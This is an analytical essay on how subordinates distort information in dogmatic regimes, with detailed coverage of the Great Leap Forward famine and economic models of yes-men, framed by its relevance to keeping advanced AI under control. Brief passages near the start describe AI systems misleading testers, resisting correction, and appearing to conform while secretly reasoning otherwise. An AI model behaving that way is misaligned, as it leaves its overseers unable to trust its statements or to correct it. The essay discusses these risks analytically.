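# Information distortion and technological disasters in dogmatic regimes

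## Why subordinates misinform rulers, and why it matters for AI

Information distortion is the gap between what people lower in an organisation know and what its decision makers hear or accept. It occurs in companies, armies and elected governments, but it is especially dangerous in dictatorships, where officials who bring bad news may lose their careers or their lives. False or missing reports contributed to the famine of China's Great Leap Forward (1958–62) and to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. In both countries the ruling party treated its doctrine as infallible, and people who knew facts that contradicted it had good reason to stay silent.

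The leaders of a dogmatic regime would face the same problem if it built AI systems able to do most skilled intellectual work. To stay in control of these systems, they would need early and accurate reports of any that misled their testers or resisted correction, but those reports would have to come from engineers and officials who have reasons to withhold them. The regime might therefore be able to build the technology but unable to control it.

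### The epistemic penalty

One recent source of the argument is *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay by David Althaus, Clare Harris and co-authors. It defines ideological fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means, including violence. Certainty matters most here, and the essay illustrates it with the declaration by Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, that "the Führer is always right" and a Khmer Rouge slogan that the party organisation could not make mistakes.

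They argue that such dogmatism carries an "epistemic penalty". People who reject evidence on principle develop science and technology more slowly, and in the long run they compete badly with more open societies. They point to the Great Leap Forward and to Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, which in their view failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". They also list strategic blunders, such as Islamic State's decision to commit fighters to holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there. The German nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues used quantum mechanics throughout the war, and the flight of Jewish scientists probably harmed Germany more than any ban on their theories.

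Fanatical regimes have nevertheless built advanced weapons, such as the V-2 rocket and the Soviet atomic bomb. Althaus and his co-authors say a regime can avoid the penalty by tolerating empirical thinking in fields that matter for its power, which they call pragmatic compartmentalisation, or by stealing technology from more open societies. The Soviet Union did both to build its first bomb. Its physicists had some protection from the ideologues, and its spies supplied an American design. Althaus and his co-authors expect theft to remain a danger with AI, since a state with skilled hackers could copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. In a reply to readers, Althaus added that fanatical regimes can keep or even advance their technical abilities while their wisdom and moral reflection decay.

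They suspect that the penalty will grow as the world becomes more complex. A regime that insists on AI systems which share its worldview may lose ground to rivals whose systems aim at the truth. But they also raise the possibility that such systems would keep the regime competitive by learning to compartmentalise as their masters do, conforming in what they tell users while reasoning empirically in secret. The regime's leaders would then be unable to take the systems' statements at face value, as with their human subordinates.

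The essay does not claim that a fanatical regime would lose control of its AI. It discusses AI systems that escape human direction and could disempower humanity, but its main fear is that fanatics will have AI that does exactly what they want, so that the worst futures come from misuse. A footnote also gives a reason to doubt that such a regime would lose control. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that a terrorist group able to build a safe superintelligence might, in the process, have acquired the humility to use it well. The authors answer that the group could steal or adapt someone else's safety methods without acquiring any humility. A regime with poor internal reporting could do the same, at least to the extent that safety methods can be copied. The claim that a dogmatic regime would fail to control its AI therefore goes beyond the essay and needs separate evidence.

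That inference also draws on different historical evidence. Althaus and his co-authors count only intentional mass killing among the worst atrocities since 1800, because they want to know what powerful people wish for. They leave out the famine of the Great Leap Forward as an unintended result of delusional agricultural theories. Anyone studying control has to look at the events they exclude, in which a government did enormous damage that it had not planned.

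### Terms

A dogmatic regime is a government that treats its ideology or leader as beyond error and punishes those who report otherwise. The category is wider than fanaticism, since it can include a cautious bureaucracy with no enthusiasm for violence. The difference matters for AI. Althaus and his co-authors find only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together produce about 0.5% of the world's output. They think it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI. They judge present-day China, which has impressive AI capabilities, to be far from truly fanatical, though still authoritarian and systematic in enforcing ideological conformity. If the argument about control applies to any state likely to build advanced AI soon, the reason is dogmatism and the punishment of bad news rather than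 fanaticism.

Information can fail in four ways on its path between those who have it and those who need it:

- A false report is a statement sent upward that the sender knows to be untrue.
- A suppressed report is bad news that someone knows and does not send upward, or stops on its way.
- A withheld warning is safety information that the authorities hold and keep from the people who need it to act safely.
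- A rejected warning is a true report that reaches the leader, who dismisses it or punishes its sender.

These failures call for different remedies. Inspectors might help a leader who receives false reports, but they don't help a leader who rejects their findings or a plant operator whose superiors have classified the manual. Cases where nobody knows the relevant fact are a separate problem, because there is no information to distort.

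Advanced AI here means AI that can do most skilled intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as humans. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, whether or not those intentions are good. An aligned system could therefore serve a tyrant. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct or stop it. An alignment failure need not lead to loss of control if someone notices it in time and someone with authority acts.

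### Pay for agreement

Subordinates may mislead a superior who doesn't want flattery and never threatens anyone. The economist Canice Prendergast showed how in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a paper about firms. The blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number X, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can work to obtain a signal S about X, and the harder the employee works, the less noise S contains. The boss also has a rougher estimate, B. The boss wants to reward effort but cannot see it. If nobody will ever learn more about X than these two estimates, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close the employee's answer is to B.

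The employee's best strategy depends on what they know about the boss. An employee who knows only that B tends to lie near X does best by working hard and reporting an honest estimate of X, because that is also the best available guess at B. Once the employee picks up a hint about the boss's opinion, the best guess at B is no longer the same as the best estimate of X. The employee then earns the most by reporting a blend of their own evidence and the boss's supposed view, with more weight on the hint the more reliable it is.

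Prendergast concluded that stronger rewards increase both effort and conformity, so a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether and accept less effort in return for honest answers. Prendergast also concluded that conformity pushes firms towards centralised decisions, because a boss gains little by asking subordinates who mostly repeat the boss's own views.

In his 2001 *Comment* on Prendergast's paper, the economist Walter Block objected that yes-men are much more a problem of governments than of firms. A company that runs on flattery loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while governments face little or no such automatic correction. Block identified a condition the model depends on, that the truth never comes out. He overstated the contrast, however, because governments also get feedback from the physical world, such as the size of a harvest or whether a reactor runs. But this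 feedback can arrive after the damage, and a ruler who controls the press and the courts can survive it for years.

A dogmatic regime is an extreme case of the model. Every official knows from the ideology what the leader believes, so nobody has to search for hints, and the punishment for a different answer is far worse than a lost bonus. Officials in such a regime would therefore probably put very little weight on their own evidence.

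### An illustration with a harvest

The numbers that follow are invented and serve only as an illustration. A leader believes that a new farming method yields 10 tonnes per hectare. A local official has seen the fields and knows that the yield is 4. The official gives the leader's belief a weight of 0.75 and the evidence a weight of 0.25, and so reports

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

The harm this does depends on who reads the report. A leader who knows the weight can subtract 7.5 from 8.5 and divide the result by 0.25 to recover the true figure of 4, so the report gives this leader all the information the official had. A credulous leader takes 8.5 as the yield, or even as good confirmation of 10 from a slightly pessimistic source. Mao Zedong was credulous in this way about the harvest claims of 1958.

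Most rulers probably fall between these two. They know that officials flatter them but not by how much, and a small error in guessing the weight can greatly change the yield they infer. If the leader assumes a weight of 0.5, the same report of 8.5 implies a yield of 7. A weight of 0.7 implies 5, and one of 0.8 implies 2.5. The problem gets worse as the true weight rises, and at a weight of 1 every official reports 10 whatever the yield.

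Prendergast's paper relies on a second source of error, which is that the official may misjudge the leader's opinion. Suppose the leader knows the weight, but the official thinks the leader's opinion is 12 when it is actually 10. The report is then 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. The leader decodes it as before and gets 10, which exactly matches his own false belief. An error of 2 in the official's guess has become an error of 6 in the leader's conclusion. Public dogma removes this confusion, since everyone knows what the leader thinks. In principle that should make reports easier to decode, but only for a leader willing to believe that officials are shading them.

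Each level of administration that a figure passes through adds to the problem, even if officials don't know the leader's opinion and know only that higher figures please. If each of five levels raises the figure it receives by 10%, the final figure is 1.1 to the fifth power, or 1.61, times the true one, so a yield of 4 becomes 6.4. At 20% per level it becomes 9.95, almost exactly what the leader expected, even though no single official has told a very large lie.

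### Fear and silence

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a ruler who, unlike Prendergast's boss, cannot count on subordinates to answer. Under what he called the dictator's dilemma, the more a ruler relies on fear, the less the ruler can learn about what subordinates and subjects think and know. Fear gives everyone a reason to act loyal, so the ruler cannot tell the loyal from the disloyal. The ruler senses this and grows more suspicious. More repression would deal with the suspected enemies, but it would also make the remaining signals of loyalty even less informative.

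In Wintrobe's account, rulers stay in power by rewarding supporters as well as by repression. Because they cannot tell how much support they have, they tend to reward people more generously than necessary, with posts, contracts and privileges that the recipients would lose if the regime fell. These rewards secure cooperation but do little to encourage officials to report bad news, because an official with a valuable privilege has more to lose by annoying the ruler who granted it.

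A ruler can also seek information from a second police service, a tolerated newspaper or an independent statistical office. But Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, two economists who model dictatorships, observe in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) that a ruler who relies on someone else's private information is in effect sharing power with that person. For example, if a ruler lets the press report freely to monitor the bureaucracy, whoever controls the press gains leverage over the ruler.

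The economist Timur Kuran studied this silence from the viewpoint of the people who keep it, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting one's beliefs because of social or political pressure. People weigh the discomfort of hiding their opinion against the punishment or isolation they would face for voicing it. Because the punishment is lighter when many people speak out, each person's choice depends on how many others have already done so.

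In a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran gave an example with ten people. Each has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the government before they will join in. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, which puts 10% of the population in opposition. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so the protest ends there and the government appears to have the support of nine people in ten. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10%, that person joins, opposition reaches 20%, the third person joins, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. People's private preferences have barely changed, and the ruler, who sees only public behaviour, would have had no warning.

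Kuran wrote chiefly about political opinions, but the same mechanism applies to facts about harvests or machines. When every member of a committee endorses a figure, each doubter may assume the others believe it, and a ruler who sees ten signatures may have evidence from only one person, or from no one. Kuran also argued that people who never hear an objection in public gradually lose the ability to formulate it, so concealment turns into real ignorance. A regime cannot then recover the truth just by promising safety to those who speak.

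### Degenerate autocracy

The rulers in these accounts would all like to know more than they do, but Egorov and Sonin ask why a ruler who could appoint the best-informed adviser in the country would deliberately choose a worse one. Their model, first circulated as a working paper in 2023, has a leader who may face a challenger in each period. She is vulnerable with probability q but does not know whether she is. She can adopt a safe policy at a cost C or a risky policy at no cost, and she falls from power only if she is vulnerable and has chosen the risky policy. Before choosing, she appoints a lieutenant. His competence, θ, is the probability that his private signal about her vulnerability is correct, and it ranges from one half, no better than a coin toss, to 1.

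The lieutenant has a temptation. If the leader survives and he has told her the truth, he receives a wage w. If she survives and he has lied, he suffers a punishment π. If she falls, her successor pays him a reward R, whose size depends on his ties to the opposition, and the leader cannot observe those ties. A lieutenant whose signal tells him that she is secure has nothing to gain by lying. A lieutenant whose signal tells him that she is in danger can assure her that all is well, let her take the risky policy and collect from the winner. He does so if

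R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / qθ] × (w + π).

The fraction in square brackets gives the odds that his alarming signal is a false alarm. For a competent lieutenant those odds are low, so betrayal carries little risk. In an invented example, the leader is vulnerable one time in five, and the wage and the punishment are both 1. A lieutenant with a competence of 0.6 who receives an alarming signal thinks it only 27% likely that she is in danger, and he will not betray her for less than 6.3 times his wage. A lieutenant with a competence of 0.9 puts the danger at 69% and will betray her for 1.9 times his wage. The two are equally honest, but the more competent one can better tell when treason will work.

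The leader can therefore lose in two ways. Her lieutenant may recognize the danger and lie about it, or he may miss it and mislead her in good faith. A more competent lieutenant is less likely to miss the danger but more likely to lie about it, and he also spares her needless precautions. She weighs these effects against how much better off she would be winning than losing. Egorov and Sonin prove that the greater this difference is, the less competent the lieutenant she appoints.

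Repression raises the stakes of losing office. A leader who executes a defeated rival is less likely to face a challenge in the next period, but she gains a permanent reputation for repression. Whoever defeats her later must consider that, if spared, she might return to power and kill again. In the model, a politician with a record of repression always executes a defeated rival who has none. A politician with a clean record executes a rival who has repressed before, provided that the risk of natural death is small. Once a leader has executed a rival, losing office therefore means losing her life, and she responds by choosing lieutenants who know less. Although each of her decisions is rational, a ruler who may have started out among able people ends up in an "informational bubble", to use the paper's term.

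The link between the leader's bubble and disaster is weaker than the rest of the argument. In the model, a leader accepts a weaker lieutenant because he lowers her chance of losing the current struggle, and the drawback is too much caution. The model doesn't explain great blunders such as a ruinous war. The paper attributes these to the same weak advisers, who also handle questions on which nobody is plotting and fail to see the harm a decision will do. It says its historical examples, from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War to the invasion of Ukraine, came from such failures of advice and not from treason. This explanation is plausible, but it goes beyond the theorem.

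As evidence for their theory, Egorov and Sonin cite work by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who used the unexpected deaths of leaders to measure how much individual leaders matter and found the strongest harmful effects under unconstrained autocrats. They also note that Vladimir Putin has given high office to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Francisco Franco appears to be a counterexample, because he brought competent technocrats into the Spanish government in the late 1950s, two decades into his rule. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression in Spain had fallen steeply beforehand, as their theory would require. In a model by Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev, the ruler resolves the dilemma differently. He appoints the most competent general and keeps him loyal by leaving his army short of money.

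None of this requires an ideology, since the leader in the model holds no doctrine. She always follows the advice she receives, because otherwise she would not pay for it. Yet Egorov and Sonin also report that before February 2022 Putin ignored military and foreign-affairs experts, in public and in private, unless they fully supported the invasion. These advisers had already spoken, so their incentives cannot explain why their warnings were rejected, but a ruler's certainty can. None of the four theories covers withheld warnings either, because in those cases the people at the top already have the information and the people next to the machine lack it.

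## The Great Leap Forward: false harvest reports and famine

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. It began in 1958, and by 1961 it had caused what is probably the deadliest famine in history. Officials reported record harvests while actual harvests shrank, and the state kept collecting and exporting grain that the villages needed. Historians disagree about how many of the deaths the false reports account for and how far they deceived Mao.

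### Record harvests on paper

Until 1957, senior officials could oppose Mao on economic questions. Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, a leading economic planner, resisted his demands for faster industrialisation. The Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 made opposition far more dangerous, since the party punished hundreds of thousands of people who had criticised it, many at its own invitation. In November 1957 Mao declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. At party conferences in 1958 he accused Zhou and Chen of "rightist conservatism" until both confessed their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the party leader of Henan province, lost his post for being cautious, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, rose to the Politburo. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), prudence now counted as disloyalty, and Mao encouraged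 provinces, counties and townships to compete with one another.

The competition over harvests started with wheat. On 8 June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan claimed a yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare (a jin is half a kilogram and a mu a fifteenth of a hectare). By the end of the month Hebei had claimed 5,103, and in September Qinghai, a cold plateau province, claimed 8,585. Rice claims were much higher. The record claim rose from 3,275 jin in Fujian on 12 July to 60,437 in Guangdong on 5 September. That is about 450 tonnes per hectare, while Chinese rice farmers today harvest about 7. Such record harvests were called "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. Some officials staged them for visitors by moving nearly ripe plants from many fields into one.

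The provincial totals were less absurd but did more harm, because Beijing used them for planning. Fan and colleagues compared the 1958 harvests reported by 22 provinces with later corrected figures and found that all 22 had over-reported. Eight of them are shown here.

| Province | Reported harvest, 1958 (million tonnes) | Actual harvest (million tonnes) | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
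| Gansu | 10.0 | 3.4 | 195% |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 192% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Guizhou | 9.0 | 5.3 | 71% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

How much a province exaggerated its harvest was a poor predictor of how severe its famine would be. Guizhou exaggerated less than most provinces but was among the three worst hit, along with Sichuan and Anhui. Guangdong reported nearly three times its actual harvest but was not among the nine worst hit.

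Leaders in Beijing knew that the provinces were exaggerating, but they corrected for it far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tonnes after allowing for inflated local figures, and 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million tonnes. A fully rational boss in Prendergast's model would have seen through the flattery, and Fan and colleagues suspect that wishful thinking prevented Mao from doing so.

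No independent source could correct the false harvest reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage. Newspapers publicized "sputniks", as claims of record harvests were called, and local officials staged the inspection tours. The national statistics bureau had no field offices and depended on local bureaus, which obeyed local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever would please those leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later, so some offices probably had accurate figures throughout.

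### Grain leaves the villages

About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Those who remained worked in huge communes, where extra effort earned a family almost nothing. Meanwhile Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the surplus. In 1958 he proposed sowing less land with grain to preserve the soil. The sown area fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959. Output then dropped by 15% in 1959 and by at least as much again in 1960.

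Since 1953 the state had been the only legal buyer of grain. From 1955 to 1957 it based each area's sales quota on a fixed normal yield. In 1958 it switched to the estimated harvest for the coming year, so exaggerated forecasts raised the quotas. In 1959 the state collected at least a tenth more grain than the year before from a much smaller crop. It took 39.7% of the harvest in the 1959–60 season, according to Bernstein's (2013) review of *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of archival documents edited by Zhou Xun. After reselling some of this grain to the countryside, the state still kept 28% of the harvest. Both shares were records.

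China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s, and another 2.7 million in 1960. At a meagre 200 kilograms per person, the 1959 exports would have fed about 21 million people for a year. State granaries held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960. Imports were negligible until 1961, when they rose from 66,000 tonnes to 5.8 million.

Grain collection became violent. An official who had reported twice the true harvest could account for the missing half only by admitting the lie or by accusing the peasants of hiding grain. In Shizhu County, Sichuan, county leaders tortured commune and brigade officials to make them find hidden grain, and those officials then went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any official who refused to take part in the beatings was a rightist. Between 20% and 50% of the commune's people died. Bernstein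 also cites a report from Liling County, Hunan, which described more than twenty kinds of torture and noted that the violence worsened at each lower level of authority.

### Counting the dead

*Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) reports that specialist demographers estimate between 18 and 32.5 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those of normal years. *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (Garnaut, 2014) traces how such estimates emerged. The first clear sign of the scale came in 1981, when the demographer Ansley Coale analysed newly released Chinese data. Four studies in the 1980s then reached totals between 27 and 29.5 million using slightly different methods. The lowest estimate Garnaut considers serious is Jiang Zhenghua's 17 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng endorsed a figure of 36 million in *Tombstone* (2008), and the historian Frank Dikötter estimated at least 45 million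 in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010).

Ó Gráda rejects the last figure. Dikötter started from an estimate of 32.5 million and raised it by almost half, because reports in the archives showed more deaths than local gazetteers did. He also assumed that 10 people in every thousand would have died each year without the famine, which Ó Gráda considers implausibly low for such a poor country. With a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated four-year toll by about 2.6 million.

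Some of the uncertainty comes from the same habits that produced the harvest figures. Officials regularly adjusted the annual population totals to fit the economic plan, which assumed growth of 2 to 3% a year. Coale found that the official death rates omitted more than a third of the deaths between the 1953 and 1964 censuses.

Fan and colleagues estimate roughly 1 million deaths in 1958, 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. Their total of about 17 million is at the low end of estimates. The deaths were very unevenly spread. In 1960 the death rate was 25.4 per thousand nationally, 68.6 in Anhui and 12.3 in Shaanxi. Within Anhui, the rate rose almost eightfold in the countryside and far less in the towns, which the state supplied first.

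The death toll remains a political issue. In 2013 and 2014 official Chinese journals promoted the work of Sun Jingxian, a retired mathematician who called the figure of thirty million a "massive rumour" and put deaths from malnutrition below 2.5 million. He thinks most of the missing people were migrants who had gone unrecorded in the household registers. Garnaut replies that Sun relied on two of the least reliable data series and ignored the censuses and fertility surveys. Even Yang Songlin, who shares Sun's scepticism, noticed that the 1964 census recorded fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census.

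### Who responded first

Fan and colleagues wanted to know whether Beijing and the provinces had the same information. They had no direct record of what officials knew in 1959, so they inferred it from what each level of government did with grain. Beijing alone decided how much left a province for other parts of China or for export. Provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to peasants who had run short, which had required Beijing's permission until a reform in 1958. They also ran the granaries and often drew on stocks without telling Beijing. If Beijing knew where people were starving, it should have taken less grain from those provinces, and provincial officials who knew should have sold more back to their villages.

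The data cover the provinces from 1954 to 1966. For each year, the study estimates how closely the two flows of grain followed the severity of the famine, after removing permanent differences between provinces and changes common to all of them. It also controls for population, urbanisation, procurement and rainfall. To guard against bad data, it uses four measures of severity: the harvest shortfall (using corrected figures), excess deaths, the size of birth cohorts in the 1990 census, and deaths among young children recorded in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women.

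On the first measure, for every 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average, the two flows changed as follows.

| Year | Grain taken out by the centre (tonnes) | Grain sold back to peasants by the province (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not significant) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
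| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

Severe floods struck parts of China in 1954 and 1956, and in both years the central government took much less grain from provinces with poor harvests. It made no such allowance in 1959 and 1960. When severity is measured by deaths, the study finds that the central government even took significantly more grain from the worse-hit provinces in 1959. Provincial officials, by contrast, returned extra grain to the worst-hit areas in 1959 and 1960, which reduced their granary stocks. The central government did not adjust for the severity of the famine until 1961.

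The gap between the two levels is striking, but the paper is a preliminary draft and has weak points. The estimated effect of total procurement on grain transfers is positive in some versions and negative in others, which suggests the model is somewhat fragile. Selling grain back could also be a routine correction by officials who had taken too much, rather than a response to famine. The help was also small. Officials who returned 15 tonnes for every 100 their province had lost knew that something was wrong, but they kept the shortage from Beijing and let people starve.

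### Why productive regions starved more

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–61* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2010) found that regions that produced more food per person had higher death rates in 1959. Usually, poor harvests do the most damage where food is already scarce. The paper also found that the country as a whole had produced almost three times what its people needed to survive. That figure must assume a very low survival ration, because Ó Gráda calculates that the official estimate for the larger 1958 harvest comes to only about 2,170 kilocalories per person per day. Still, there was probably enough food to prevent mass starvation if the state had distributed it evenly.

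Meng and her co-authors attribute the pattern to two features of procurement. The state took a larger share from productive regions, and it could not easily adjust the amount after a harvest failed. To see why this combination is deadly, suppose that two farming regions and a city have equal populations, and that each needs 100 tons of grain to survive. The farming regions normally harvest 225 and 150 tons, 375 in total, or 125 for each of the three. To divide the grain equally, the state takes 100 tons from the first region and 25 from the second for the city.

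Then both harvests fall by 20%, to 180 and 120 tons. The total of 300 tons is exactly enough for everyone. With good information, the state would take 80 tons from the first region and 20 from the second. If it still takes the old amounts of 100 and 25 tons, the first region keeps 80 tons, the second keeps 95, and the city still receives 125. People starve in both farming regions, but the shortage is four times as large in the more productive one.

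In this example, famine occurs even though nobody lies, because the planners fix the amounts in advance and cannot learn about the bad harvest in time. False reports make the famine worse. If officials in the first region claim a harvest of 250 tons and the state takes the extra 25, the region is left with only 55 tons.

Fan and colleagues object that the system was not normally so rigid. After the floods of 1954, the state cut its purchases in Hubei from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in 450,000 tonnes. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose harvests fell tended to deliver less. They conclude that the system stopped adjusting because Beijing no longer knew where the harvest had failed. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since even a flexible system can adjust only to the harvests reported to it.

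Some provincial leaders took more grain from their peasants than others did. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attributed the difference to career incentives. They compared leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with alternates, who had no vote. Provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher and an excess death rate about 1.1 per thousand higher. Full membership brought much greater power and privileges, so alternates had a lot to gain from impressing Beijing. Full members could hope only for promotion to the Politburo, which very few reached. If ideological conviction had been the main motive, rank should have mattered less.

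Conditions also varied within provinces. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall, 2011) uses county data on deaths, harvests, rainfall and temperature to challenge historians who blame Mao and the central leadership almost entirely. Bramall found that weather played a minor role and that the leadership's zeal contributed a good deal, but that local officials' responses to its orders also mattered considerably.

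### What Mao heard before Lushan

At first, truthful reports reached Beijing. In April 1958, before the "sputnik" harvest claims, the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports about food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and in Gansu 795 had died. The summary blamed local officials for failing to uncover the shortages and mentioned their fear of being labeled rightists.

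In October 1958, Mao expressed concern about 40,000 deaths from starvation in Yunnan. Bernstein's article *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) describes how, late that autumn, Mao condemned working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause of the abuses, but he wanted to correct them without giving up the campaign.

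When grain deliveries fell short in the winter of 1958–59, Mao attributed the shortfall to hidden grain rather than a bad harvest. In February 1959 he endorsed a report from Guangdong which claimed that villages were hiding grain, and he declared the problem national. A few days later, at a conference in Zhengzhou, he partly defended the peasants because the communes had been seizing what they produced. Villagers did hide grain where they could, but a village that failed to deliver might also have had nothing left. A leader who expected concealment would take every missed delivery as further proof of it.

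In April 1959 Mao learned that 25 million people in fifteen provinces were short of food, and had the report flown to the provincial leaders with instructions to deal with the emergency. Later that month he wrote to officials at every level down to the production teams, telling them to report only what they had actually harvested and admitting that pressure from above had produced many of the lies. He also postponed the plan to sow less land to the distant future. He now knew that the figures were false and roughly why, but he still greatly underestimated the damage.

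### The Shanghai notes

Other historians take a much harsher view of the same spring. In a 2010 newspaper article, *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter argues that Mao knew about the horror and still demanded more grain. His most famous evidence is a remark that Mao made at a party meeting in Shanghai in March 1959. When food was short, Mao said, it was better to "let half of the people die" and leave enough for the rest. In *A calamity made by man*, a review of two books on the famine, O'Neill called this irrefutable proof that Mao condoned mass starvation.

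The remark looks different in context. The Wilson Center's *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959), a transcript of notes from the Hebei provincial archives, records what Mao said on 26 March while the planner Bo Yibo was reporting on industry. Bo was discussing the need to cancel construction projects when Deng Xiaoping remarked that the cuts had to be bloody. Mao agreed, and said scattering resources would wreck the Leap. If nobody had enough to eat, he asked, should everyone die, or half? He then said he would approve all 1,078 planned projects if the ministries could complete them, but saw no point in starting so many if they couldn't.

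The people in this remark appear to stand for building projects. In the copy that Dikötter obtained from Gansu, the remark is a statement instead of a question, but it still follows a call to cut the 1,078 projects to 500, as Garnaut pointed out in a 2013 article. Dikötter replied that this would be a strange metaphor to choose in the middle of a famine. It was certainly callous, but it was not an order to starve anybody. Bernstein, who discusses the remark together with Mao's comments on grain, also reads it as hyperbole and compares it to Mao's casual talk about half of humanity dying in a nuclear war.

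Mao's remarks about grain the previous day are more damning. He called the shortfalls in procurement "terrible" in some respects and urged every province to copy Henan, which had acted early. He added that the peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop. Bernstein thinks that these remarks helped inspire the brutal collections of the following winter. The talk of mass death also lost its context as it spread down the hierarchy. A poster in Shandong soon claimed that Mao had ordered half the population to starve. In Sichuan, the secretary of a commune where more than 14% of the members had died dismissed a few deaths as nothing and said that socialism made them inevitable.

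The Hebei notes also show how little Mao trusted his informants. The ministries had planned 98 rolling mills for the first quarter and could deliver no more than 20. Mao complained that they invited only managers and party secretaries to their meetings, and never the workshop heads who might contradict them. He said that he did not read the *People's Daily*, and that nobody could tell whether things had improved just because a report said so. He suspected managers of concealing figures to hide their true position. He wanted to use subordinates against their superiors, as the party had recently used brigade secretaries to check on communes and counties.

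### Lushan and after

In July 1959 the party leadership met at Lushan, a mountain resort, where many expected it to moderate the Leap further. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long private letter that praised the campaign's achievements but criticised its radicalism and the false reports of high yields. Mao had the letter copied for the whole conference, denounced Peng and removed him from his post.

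Peng's warning was rejected, though his letter had not warned of famine or mentioned any deaths from hunger. He lost his position partly for saying that the harvest figures were false, which Mao himself had said in April. Other officials could see that they now risked punishment if they repeated the point. The party then began a new campaign against rightists and gave 3.65 million officials that label. In 1961 it conceded that 70% of them had been wrongly labelled. Bernstein takes the number as a sign that many officials had refused to join in the violence or had opposed it in some way.

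Local officials and villagers kept trying to reach Beijing. Bernstein counts six cases in the collection in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao or to senior party bodies. In Guizhou a county secretary ordered the police to hold back a hundred letters. One came from a propaganda official who had described the exaggerated output and the mass starvation, and the county sent him to hard labour. Villagers in Shizhu walked to neighbouring counties to post their letters. The few provincial reports of shortages that reached Beijing in 1959 had little effect, because the centre told the provinces to find a solution themselves. Some months later the provinces reported that everything was under control, although the famine had grown worse.

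The most notorious case is Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people, one in seven, died of hunger and violence, most of them between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders stopped refugees from leaving and tried hard to hide the disaster. Mao received a full report on 24 October 1960, half a year after the worst of the famine there.

### Ignorance or low priority

Fan and colleagues conclude that the central government was largely unaware of the famine in 1959 and 1960. Their grain figures alone cannot establish this, because a government that knew about the hunger but cared more about industry, exports and the cities would also have sent no relief. They reply that the government helped after the floods of 1954 and 1956, that the party depended on peasant support, and that Mao lost much of his authority once the famine became known. These points are reasonable, but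 helping flood victims in 1954 did not require Mao to admit that his campaign had failed.

The grain exports don't settle whether the leaders were deceived either, since a callous government might also have exported grain. The reduction in sown land is better evidence. Even a government indifferent to the peasants would have wanted their grain and had no reason to grow less of it, so Mao and his colleagues must have believed there was a large surplus when they decided on the cut in 1958. The decision doesn't show what they believed in 1960.

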